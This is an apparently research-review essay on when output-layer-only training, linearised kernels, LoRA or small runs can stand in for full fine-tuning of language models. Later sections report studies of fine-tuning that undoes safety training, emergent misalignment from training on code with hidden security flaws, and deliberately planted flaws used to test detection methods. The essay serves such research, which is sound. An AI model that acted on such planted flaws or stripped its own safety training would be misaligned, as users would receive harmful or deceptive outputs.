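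For ordinary next-token prediction, a later output layer did help. In Pythia-1B, decoding the hidden states from step 256 with the output layer from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Decoding the hidden states from step 512 with that same layer lowered the loss by only 0.15 nats. The output layer therefore lagged behind the body at first and had mostly caught up a few hundred steps later.

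Swaps between distant checkpoints need care because the two checkpoints may use different coordinates. A model could rotate all its hidden states and its output layer together without changing any prediction. On the agreement prompts, swapping in the final output layer raised the accuracy of Pythia-1B's step-1,000 hidden states from 0.800 to 0.925. But when He and colleagues first rotated the final output layer to match the step-1,000 one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566. The gain therefore depended on how the two matrices were oriented, so it does not by itself show that the later output layer was better.

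Fine-tuning may behave differently from pretraining. Pythia's output layer changed most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. After that, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with their own output layer or one from a neighbouring checkpoint. Fine-tuning starts long after this period and usually moves the weights much less, so I expect smaller lags and less rotation, but both need to be measured.

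Some gaps between what the hidden states contain and what the model outputs last until fine-tuning begins. After prompts like "The author that admires the senators", the fully pretrained Pythia-6.9B chose the right verb form 75% of the time, while a probe identified the subject's number every time. A probe on the untrained model was right 73% of the time. Here a head-only update might improve the model a good deal, because the hidden states already contain the information the task needs.

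A change in the output layer can also have a large effect early in training and little effect later. He et al. trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the output layer's learning rate. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with four times the usual rate had a loss 1.20 nats below the baseline. After 10 billion tokens, the losses of all the models were within 0.06 nats of each other. They ran each setting only once, and the output layer held 42% of the parameters, far more than in a large model. But the result shows that judging the output layer's importance from the start of a run can be misleading.

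### Fast changes in behaviour, slow changes in representations

The best case for treating hidden states as fixed comes from the grammar experiments that Luo and colleagues published in November 2026. Their artificial grammar starts each sequence with a single symbol and replaces every symbol with a pair in each of four rounds, producing 16 tokens. Each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol has 6, 8 or 10 possible pairs, depending on the experiment. No two symbols share a pair, so each sequence has only one possible derivation.

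The fine-tuning sequences used only half of the alternatives for each symbol. Before fine-tuning, about half of the rules in the model's own sequences were absent from the new data. This share soon fell to nearly zero, starting with the rules closest to the tokens. The time this took for rules at level ℓ was proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of alternatives kept for each symbol. With three alternatives kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it.

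To test whether the model could still interpret the deleted rules, the researchers replaced a pair in the text with a deleted alternative for the same symbol. Both versions should lead to the same prediction, and for a long time they produced almost the same hidden state. The model could also still use deleted rules in the preceding text to predict what came next. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

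Across learning rates η of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, the number of steps before the behaviour changed was proportional to 1/η, while the number before the representations changed was proportional to 1/η². When the learning rate was tripled, the behaviour therefore changed after a third as many steps and the representations after a ninth as many.

Luo and colleagues explain this by how parameters move under Adam, where each step is about η in size. A parameter that keeps moving in the same direction covers a distance of about ηt in t steps, so the number of steps needed to reach a given distance is proportional to 1/η. A parameter that moves in random directions covers only about η√t, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/η². On this account, a consistent gradient changes the behaviour, and accumulated noise later degrades the representations.

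They tested the explanation by changing the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The deleted rules then stopped becoming rarer, but the representations declined on the same schedule as before, so continued pressure against the deleted rules was not the cause. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decline, while strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, made it happen earlier.

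The number of steps alone therefore does not show whether hidden states are still close to fixed. A higher learning rate shortens the period in which they stay close to fixed, even relative to the time the behaviour takes to change. Tripling the rate divides the ratio of the first time to the second by three.

The same order of events appeared in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a model of about 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing in French long before step 100. Only after about step 100 did its hidden states for normal French sentences start to resemble those for shuffled versions of the same sentences, a sign that it was losing the ability to understand French. When trained on both languages again, the model recovered its French almost immediately if the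 retraining began before that point, and much more slowly if it began later. An English–Turkish model gave similar results.

The slow phase began much earlier here than in the grammar experiments. With 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step, 100 steps is about 3.3 million tokens, a small fine-tuning run. When the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models to use particular code formatting, they found a similar separation only in some cases.

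### Why intact representations do not single out the output layer

The grammar experiments do not show that the output layer caused the change in behaviour, even though the representations seemed to stay intact. Their similarity measure compares two texts at the same checkpoint, not one text before and after training. If the body moved both hidden states by the same amount in the same direction, the two would stay just as similar, but the score of every token could change.

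The grammar models and the bilingual models also had tied embeddings, so training only the output layer would require a separate copy of it.

A further experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that fixed features are not the full explanation. They compared the transformer with a linearised version, in which every parameter can change but the gradients of the scores keep their pretrained values. Both versions dropped the deleted lowest-level rules equally quickly. The linearised version was slower at higher levels, so the full model's speed there depended on its gradients changing during training. The fixed-feature theory still predicts the right timing for those levels, and the researchers say that why it does so is an open problem.

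Even the agreement at the lowest level is not evidence that the output layer accounts for the change, because the linearised model can change the body as well. A head-only run on the same grammar would settle the question. If it dropped the deleted rules as quickly as full fine-tuning, updating the output layer would at least be sufficient for the change. A swap would then show whether the output layer also accounts for the change in the full run.

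### Reinforcement learning on the output layer alone

The clearest failure of a head-only run comes from Tomihari's two-stage recipe for Pythia-2.8B, where GRPO on the output layer alone hardly raised the reward. That stage lasted one epoch and was followed by six epochs of full training, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ in both stages. Over three runs, the largest gain came in the first epoch of full training.

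The two epochs are a fairly good comparison because they had the same length and learning rate. But under Adam, a head-only run at the same learning rate changes the weights much less in total, because the output layer contains only about 5% of this model's parameters. The output layer's average norm rose from 0.9892 to 0.9893 in the head-only stage. If that is an average over rows, a typical weight is about 0.02, and changing it by 1% would take about 2,000 steps in the same direction. A head-only run with a higher learning rate would show whether the output layer was unable to raise the reward or had not changed enough to do so.

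Tomihari also listed the five tokens whose output-layer rows changed most under each method.

| Full GRPO | Head-only stage | Head-only stage, then full GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| bringing | end-of-document marker | end-of-document marker |
| Several | Supplementary | Appendix |
| it | Whilst | form-feed character |
| Conduct | Ibid | another control character |
| biomark | line break | Notice |

The first two columns have no token in common, but this is only weak evidence against the proxy. Tomihari also ran the experiment with RLOO instead of GRPO, and the top five tokens for full RLOO were "glanced", "effect", "No", "NOTES" and "Tags", none of which are in the top five for full GRPO. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, five are too few to distinguish a real difference from ordinary variation between runs.

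The kind of token affected is better evidence. Starting with a head-only stage led to large changes for markers, control characters and words from document headings under both methods, and the end-of-document marker was in the top five both times. A head-only run therefore seems to change different rows from a full run. Rank correlations over the whole vocabulary would show how much the two differ, with two full runs from different seeds as a reference.

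After the head-only epoch, full training reached a higher reward early on than ordinary GRPO did. The comparison slightly favors the two-stage model, which had an extra epoch of training. But that epoch raised the reward very little by itself, so it may have helped by changing how the body learned afterwards. It could do this because the body's gradient passes through the output layer. Such an effect wouldn't show up in the head-only run's reward or in a one-step test.

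### Linear probing against fine-tuning

Researchers have compared head-only training with full training over longer runs in text and image classification, where head-only training is called "linear probing". The procedure is the same as for the linear probes above, but the aim is to use the classifier rather than to inspect the hidden states.

In *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar and colleagues proposed linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. This often gave better accuracy than either method alone, including on data unlike the training set. They explained that a new classifier starts with random weights and makes large errors, which full fine-tuning corrects partly by changing the hidden states. In the simple linear network they analysed, inputs at right angles to all the training inputs keep their old hidden states, which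 may no longer suit the new classifier. Training the classifier first leaves smaller errors, so full fine-tuning changes the hidden states less.

Tomihari and Sato added a reason based on the classifier's norm. When the body is trained, the change in the hidden states is proportional to the norm, but the resulting change in the scores is proportional to its square. A classifier with 26 times the norm, as on CB, therefore produces the same change in scores with about one twenty-sixth of the change in hidden states. In their RTE experiments with LoRA adapters, hidden states moved by 10.6 on average without linear probing and by 4.63 with it.

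Training the classifier first, by linear probing, also affected what the body could learn. The body's gradients predicted the classes in CB with 79.8% accuracy at the start of ordinary fine-tuning and 86.3% accuracy after linear probing. A head-only stage can therefore make later updates to the body more useful, which agrees with the pattern in Tomihari's reinforcement learning runs.

The reason must be different for language models, though. In Pythia-2.8B, the head-only stage barely changed the output layer's norm, and hidden states later moved about as far as they did under ordinary GRPO. A language model's output layer has already been pretrained, so it doesn't start with the large random errors that make linear probing so helpful for classifiers. The classification results are a good reason to check for interactions between the output layer and the body, but we can't use them to predict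 how large those interactions will be in a language model.

### Where fine-tuned facts end up

Swapping weights can also show which part of a model stores something it has learned. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on made-up facts about which actors had appeared in films together. They then ran the original model on prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", replacing some of its weights with fine-tuned ones while it processed chosen words. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

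Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last word of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some models, one of the two positions was enough for some prompts.

In their main experiments, Nief and colleagues recovered the names using the fine-tuned body with the original output layer, so the output layer was not the source of the new facts. Using the fine-tuned output layer instead changed accuracy somewhat, mainly when they had replaced the weights at only one place, but the overall pattern was the same. Of the four combinations above, new hidden states with the old output layer show most of the effect.

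To narrow down the location further in Gemma and Llama, they copied weights from a model that had learned the facts into one that had learned the same kind of sentence but not those facts. At the last word, replacing just the feedforward layers and the matrices that write attention's results back into the hidden state, in the last quarter of the network, recovered most of the accuracy. A study that finds late layers important therefore doesn't support an output-layer proxy, since the important weights may be in these late layers rather than in the output layer.

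This makes sense because an output-layer update tends to make a trained name more likely after every text, whereas a fact about one actor should affect only texts that mention that actor. A head-only run might still learn some of the facts if the actors' names produced sufficiently different hidden states. The grafting results don't rule this out, because they show only where full fine-tuning put the facts.

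Counting the top five names can miss changes in probability that don't affect the order, and the output layer may have contributed more to the probabilities than to the ranking. The test also worked less well on real text. After Gemma trained on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, the two places together still recovered nearly all of the accuracy, but each was weaker by itself.

### A schedule of checks

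Anyone using the proxy over a long run should choose a fixed set of texts before training, including some unlike the training data, and record the model's hidden states for them at each checkpoint. For Llama-3-8B, the hidden states at 50,000 positions take up only about 0.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Decoding the old and new hidden states with both the old and new output layers then gives all four combinations without running the body again. The final normalisation layer counts as part of the body here, as it does for He and colleagues, so each hidden state should be normalised with the layer from its own checkpoint.

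A separate head-only run should continue alongside the full one, ideally repeated at a few learning rates. If the head-only run ends with the same behaviour as the full run, but the swaps show that the full run's behaviour came from changes to the body, the proxy can be used to forecast the behaviour but not to explain how full training produced it. A second full run with another random seed gives a standard for comparison, because a head-only run can't be expected to match a full run more closely than two full runs match each other.

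The checkpoints should be spaced by a constant factor, because the changes Luo and colleagues observed were orders of magnitude apart. The steps below are starting points for a small learning rate. Tripling the rate may bring changes in behaviour three times sooner and drift in the hidden states nine times sooner, so the later checks should then come earlier in training.

| Training step | What to check | When to stop relying on the proxy |
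|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whether the output layer will train, and whether it shares its weights with the input embedding | The output layer is frozen, or the head-only run also changes the input |
| 1 | Full, head-only and body-only steps from the same checkpoint | The head-only step predicts token changes no better than simple baselines do |
| 10 and 30 | The four combinations, and the separate head-only run | The new output layer with the old hidden states gives the wrong direction for many of the largest changes |
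| 100 and 300 | The same, plus the behaviour of interest and how far each text's hidden state has moved since step 0 | The new hidden states with the old output layer already produce most of the new behaviour |
| 1,000, 3,000 and so on | The same, plus linear probes for abilities that should survive and a repeat of the one-step test | The output layer's share differs greatly between old and new hidden states, or the probes start to fail |
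| End of training | Reward or accuracy of the full and head-only runs, and rank correlations between their token changes | The head-only run differs from the full run much more than a second full run does |

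## When other cheap approximations of training can be trusted

An output-layer proxy saves computation by keeping most of a model's parameters fixed. Researchers also approximate training by treating the model as linear, allowing only low-rank changes to its weights, or using a smaller model or dataset. They have tested several of these approximations more thoroughly than the output-layer proxy, so the results help show which tests the proxy would have to pass.

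### Treating the model as linear

Linearised training, which Luo and colleagues used in one of their grammar experiments, replaces a model's output f with a straight-line approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

Because the gradients keep their starting values, the inner product of two texts' gradients also stays fixed:

k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

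This function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), is the coupling from earlier sections, computed for the model's raw outputs instead of its log-probabilities. In an infinitely wide network with suitable random starting weights, the kernel stays constant during training, which makes the linear approximation exact. This guarantee doesn't cover a pretrained language model, because it has finite width and doesn't start from random weights.

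Suppose a model has two parameters, a = 2 and b = 3, and its output for an input x is abx. For x = 1, the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2). If training raises both parameters by 0.1, the linear approximation gives 6.5 and the true output is 6.51. If training raises both by 1, the approximation gives 11 and the true output is 12.

The kernel in this example is (a² + b²)xx′. When both parameters rise by 1, it grows from 13xx′ to 25xx′, by the same factor for every pair of inputs. The starting kernel would therefore still show which training inputs affect a given input most, though not how fast the outputs change. Much recent work on fine-tuning relies on this condition, which is weaker than a constant kernel because the kernel keeps its proportions while its overall size changes.

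Head-only training meets even the stronger condition, because a token's score is exactly linear in the output layer's weights when the hidden states are fixed. But this doesn't justify using the output layer alone to explain a full update. A stable kernel justifies using gradients from the start of training, but not leaving out the gradients for the body's weights.

### How stable the kernel is in practice

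Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, computed the kernel matrix on 100 financial texts before and during fine-tuning, and compared the two by cosine similarity, which ignores overall scale. After ten epochs of full fine-tuning, the similarity was 0.996 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.985 for Qwen3-8B, 0.988 for Hermes3-8B and 0.998 for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. With LoRA, the similarity for Llama stayed above 0.997 for 50 epochs, except at a very high learning rate that made training diverge.

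The kernel may be less stable than these numbers suggest. At a similarity of 0.985, the part of the new kernel that isn't a rescaled copy of the old one is about 17% as large as the part that is. The similarity can be high even when the order of the effects has changed completely. If every entry is about 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and training replaces that variation with unrelated variation, the similarity is still 0.9975. Wang, Liu and colleagues use the kernel to rank training examples, so a rank correlation between the old and new entries would be a better test.

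They also tested whether the starting kernel could predict the result of training. Kernel regression, which fits labels using only the kernel, reached 71.6% accuracy on financial tasks, compared with 77.3% for fine-tuning. It did slightly better than fine-tuning on legal tasks (54.5% against 52.4%) and on detecting depression from forum posts (88.4% against 85.1%). Methods with similar accuracies can still make different predictions, and on the two-class depression task these two could disagree about as many as 26% of the users.

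The selection experiment is closer to practical use. The researchers added 9,000 general examples to 1,000 examples from a specialist field and fine-tuned on the mixture. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score over eight tasks was 68.7 with the specialist data alone, 74.3 with random additions and 76.6 with additions selected using the kernel, so most of the gain came from more data. For Qwen3-8B, random additions lowered the average from 74.4 to 72.9, while additions selected using the kernel raised it to 78.6. The Qwen3-8B result is better evidence that the selection helped.

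Their kernel is an approximation. To avoid computing a gradient for every output, they took the gradient of the sum of all the outputs, which adds a term for every pair of different outputs. The reason to trust this shortcut is a check in which the simplified kernel and the standard one had rank correlations between 0.957 and 0.999. They justify it by the low similarity between the gradients of different outputs, about 0.02 on average, but that is not enough. With 128,256 outputs and gradients of equal length, an average of +0.02 would make the extra terms add up to more than 2,500 times the total of the terms they wanted.

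### Keeping fine-tuning close to linear

A researcher can make fine-tuning more nearly linear by adding a penalty to the loss that pulls the parameters θ towards their pretrained values θ₀. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) used the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. A penalty of this kind also delayed the drift of hidden states in the grammar experiments by Luo and colleagues.

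Rahimi Afzal and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between the penalised model and its linear version, assuming squared loss and gradient descent. They then trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base with the usual cross-entropy loss and AdamW instead. The table gives accuracy and the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2 whether a review is positive.

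| Penalty λ | CoLA divergence | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 divergence | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 79.7 | 0.540 | 91.6 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 80.2 | 0.545 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 79.6 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.106 | 74.6 | 0.320 | 89.3 |

A penalty of 10 brought both models closer to their linear versions while barely reducing accuracy. But the remaining divergence on SST-2, 0.433, is large. If it is an average per example, it equals the divergence between giving a class a probability of 95% and giving it about 54%. On SST-2, a penalty of 1 kept the parameters much closer to their starting values than no penalty did, yet the divergence hardly changed. Distance from the starting point is therefore an imperfect measure of how close training was to linear.

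The researchers also propose using the kernel to choose which layers to fine-tune. They use its condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and a lower number should mean better results. With one fixed choice of layers, tasks with lower condition numbers had lower losses. On the Yelp review dataset, though, the condition number ranged from 39 to 4,167 across four choices of layers and matrices, while accuracy ranged only from 88.20% to 88.24%. These results are evidence that the kernel can be used to identify easy tasks, but they don't show that it can be used to choose the right layers.

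### A theory that relies on a stable kernel

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) use kernel stability to explain why fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training. They define an alignment score, the probability that the model's answer meets some standard, and derive how a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. The change has two parts. A "driving force" depends on the new training data, and a "rebound force" depends on the model's current predictions and tends to undo earlier changes. In both parts, the kernel determines how strongly one text affects another.

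The theory predicts that safety training on less varied answers is easier to reverse. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a mixture of styles, and then fine-tuned them on unsafe answers or on ordinary instructions. Models trained on the less varied sets lost their safety faster, even when the researchers compared them at the same level of safety.

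In another experiment, models were trained in one direction, then in reverse until the score was back near its original value, and then in the first direction again. They learned faster the second time, especially after a longer first stage. According to the theory, this was because the distributions of acceptable and unacceptable answers were still changed by the first stage, even though the score had recovered.

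A change in the kernel could produce the same result. If the first stage altered the features the model uses for safety, the gradients of safety examples could be more alike, or larger, when training resumed. The theory assumes this effect is negligible, and the experiment doesn't test that assumption. Measuring the kernel on a fixed set of texts before the first and third stages would separate the two explanations.

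Huang, Chen and Dong call their experiments "consistency evidence" because they could not measure the two forces in a large model. They support the stability assumption with earlier experiments by Ren and Sutherland, which also used full supervised fine-tuning over short runs. They limit their claims to that setting and leave open whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

### Training with low-rank changes

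LoRA restricts which updates are possible, rather than approximating the gradient of a full update. It freezes a weight matrix and adds a change of the form (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices that share an inner dimension r, called the rank, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

The usual justification is that fine-tuning needs few independent directions of change. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) gives the standard definition of a task's intrinsic dimension. The parameters are expressed as θ₀ + P(z), where z contains d numbers and P maps them into the full parameter space. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d for which training z alone reaches a chosen level of performance.

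The answer depends on both the task and P. Early studies used random projections, but training in a random subspace can work poorly in larger models, so the paper uses LoRA adapters of different sizes instead. Its measurements describe how much capacity a task needs with LoRA, and other choices of P can give very different numbers. In an extreme case cited in *Neural Thickets* (2026), Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters.

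### Equal scores from different changes

LoRA and full fine-tuning often reach the same score when both use a suitable learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares them on recognising unsafe prompts, with 15 random seeds for each method. With tuned learning rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, and the 90% confidence interval ruled out a gap of one percentage point. With the original learning rates, LoRA scored 1.88 points lower than full fine-tuning, and the comparison was inconclusive. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, also reports that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning.

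LoRA and full fine-tuning can still change a model's weights differently. In the reinforcement learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. It also left the input embedding and the output layer unchanged, while full fine-tuning changed both.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found differences in structure as well as size. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. After LoRA training, some of the strongest directions were unlike any in the pretrained matrix. The researchers call these "intruder dimensions" and almost never found them after full fine-tuning.

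Test accuracy barely reflects these directions. Across LoRA runs on RoBERTa-base, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.971 with the loss on text like that used in pretraining, but no significant correlation with test accuracy. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, shrinking the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size lowered accuracy by only 0.1% but removed a third of the forgetting.

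Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning also depends on the circumstances. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it usually forgot less after training on one task, but more after training on six tasks in turn. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, in a simplified network, LoRA preserves the features of an old task only if individual units have not yet specialised in them. Once they have, it forgets as much as full fine-tuning does.

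Differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning can affect safety research. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model misbehave much more widely. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. After LoRA training, 3.41% of its answers were coherent but misaligned, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Full fine-tuning stayed near zero even in a run whose training loss matched LoRA's, so the gap was not simply due to one method fitting the data better.

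The researchers found a direction in the hidden states that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones, and measured how much of each weight update pointed along it, relative to chance. The figure was 3.68 for LoRA and 1.43 for full fine-tuning. When they used a direction built from independent data, every figure was between 1.04 and 1.49, so the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends on how the direction was chosen.

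The behavioural result has exceptions too. With one of five random seeds, LoRA also produced almost no misaligned answers. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the rate of misaligned answers after LoRA training was low at every rank. When the training data contained openly bad medical advice, full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model made about 22% of answers misaligned. LoRA is therefore not generally the riskier method, but a LoRA run can poorly predict what full fine-tuning on the same data would do, even when both methods learn the task.

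### A small subspace can be the wrong one

If fine-tuning needs few dimensions, they might be the ones where the gradient is largest. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari and colleagues (2018) found that soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly in the subspace of the few directions in which the loss curves most steeply. They suggested that learning may happen mostly in that subspace.

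Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the suggestion in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* by restricting the updates. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) sets out the two versions of SGD that they compared. Let g be the gradient and P the projection onto the steep directions:

- Dom-SGD keeps only the steep part: θ ← θ − ηPg
- Bulk-SGD keeps only the rest: θ ← θ − η(I − P)g

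The training loss stopped falling under Dom-SGD, which should have worked nearly as well as ordinary training if most learning happened in the steep directions. Song and colleagues saw similar behaviour with momentum and with adaptive optimizers, and they call the alignment between the gradient and the steep directions spurious.

A loss shaped like a long, narrow valley shows how this can happen. Let the loss be 50x² + ½(y − 10)², starting at x = 0.5 and y = 0. The gradient is (50, −10), so the steep direction x accounts for 96% of its squared length. With a step size of 0.02, x alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 without reducing the loss, while y moves 2% of the remaining distance to 10 at each step. After 100 ordinary steps, the loss falls from 62.5 to 13.4. Updating only y gives the same result, while updating only x leaves the loss at 62.5.

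Similarly, neither a large share of the gradient in the output layer nor a low intrinsic dimension would show that the learning happens in that layer. Tomihari's head-only stage trained about 129 million parameters, roughly ten million times as many as the 13 that Morris and colleagues needed, and hardly raised the reward. The tasks and training methods differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that the number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to how much training will help.

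Removing a part of the update is as informative as keeping only that part. For the output layer, this means freezing it and training the rest of the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues did this in their LoRA runs, and the best data selection still raised Llama's average score by 8.7 points over the original model. A large gain on those tasks therefore did not require changing the output layer, though a full update might still have changed it.

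### Small training runs as a guide to large ones

Teams that prepare pretraining data often train a small model on each candidate dataset and choose the one that gives the best result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, tested whether the resulting ranking of datasets holds for larger models. They made 23 datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. For the larger models, they tuned the training settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would.

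With standard learning rates, the dataset rankings from small models of 70 to 125 million parameters had a rank correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from GPT2-Large. With learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small models. Choosing a dataset based on the small models' rankings at standard rates could raise validation loss by more than 0.25.

The explanation starts from one gradient step. If a is the inner product of the training and validation gradients, and c measures the curvature of the validation loss along the step, the validation loss changes by about

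−ηa + (η²/2)c

Suppose dataset A has gradient alignment a = 10 and curvature c = 300, and dataset B has a = 8 and c = 100. At a learning rate of 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.0099 and B by 0.0080. At 0.03, A lowers it by 0.165 and B by 0.195, so the order reverses. A very small learning rate makes the curvature term negligible and leaves the gradient alignment, which seems to be more consistent across model sizes.

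Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that wide random-feature models trained at small enough learning rates are likely to keep the order of two datasets. These models have fixed hidden features and train only the output weights, so the theorem is about head-only training. The evidence for full training comes from the experiments.

Those experiments tested the right thing by directly checking the order of the datasets, which was all the researchers needed. A small model trained at a tiny learning rate ends with a much higher loss than a well-trained large one, but the losses didn't need to match. The largest models had only a billion parameters, though, and the researchers trained for a single epoch. The result also concerns whole datasets, where the effects of billions of tokens average out, so it is weak evidence about whether a small run could rank individual examples or tokens.

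### Narrow datasets as a stand-in for broad training

Safety researchers often fine-tune a model on a narrow dataset to give it a known flaw, then use it to test methods for finding flaws. Minder, Dumas and colleagues warned in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025) that such models can be unrealistically easy to read. They studied 33, including models trained on false facts, harmful advice and a secret-word game.

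The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer hidden states at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into tokens, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, translating the differences gave words such as "Culinary", and adding them made the model answer unrelated requests with recipes.

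They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. With five questions, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces remained when the researchers compared the narrowly trained chat model with the base model, even though that comparison also included all the changes from chat training. Ordinary chat training alone left little or no readable trace.

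These traces probably arise because every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so the model can lower its loss by always leaning towards that subject. Replacing the hidden states' component along the shared direction with the original model's raised the loss on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, lowered it on ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly reduced the traces, but in Llama 3.2 1B it also made the training less effective at teaching the intended false facts.

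An output-layer proxy could agree more closely with full fine-tuning on test models trained on narrow data than on those trained on broad data. Training on a narrow dataset makes the same tokens more likely after almost every text, and the output-layer term represents this kind of change best. After broad training, the right tokens depend more on the text. Testing the proxy on both kinds of data would measure any difference in agreement.

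### What the reliable cases have in common

Smaller steps make the output-layer formulas more accurate, but they don't make the output layer more representative of the model. When a step is ten times smaller, the error of a linear approximation is also about ten times smaller relative to the change itself. The relative error from leaving out the body stays about the same, because the contributions of the body and the output layer both shrink in proportion to the step. If the body supplies 60% of a token's change at one small learning rate, it supplies about 60% at a tenth of that rate.

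If the kernel is stable, a researcher can measure couplings once and use them over many steps. The same works for an output-layer proxy only if the output layer's share of each coupling is also stable. Suppose the coupling between two texts is 10 at the start of training, with 8 from the output layer and 2 from the body. Later it is still 10, but with 3 from the output layer and 7 from the body. A test of the full kernel would show no change, even though the proxy's estimate would have fallen from 8 to 3.

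What an approximation leaves out does no harm if it is small or irrelevant to the question. A LoRA run that freezes the output layer can't show which rows of that layer change in full fine-tuning, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants an accurate classifier. Likewise, an output-layer analysis omits nothing relevant if the question is what head-only training would do.

The test also has to measure what the conclusion is about. Drake and Eberstadt found misaligned answers at rates of 3.41% and 0.34%, a difference that might not show up in an average benchmark score. A researcher who used an output-layer proxy to find the training examples behind such answers should therefore retrain without those examples and count the misaligned answers again. At a rate of 3.41%, a sample of 800 answers would contain about 27 misaligned ones, give or take 5. Detecting a fall of one third would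 take several thousand answers from each model, and several training seeds.
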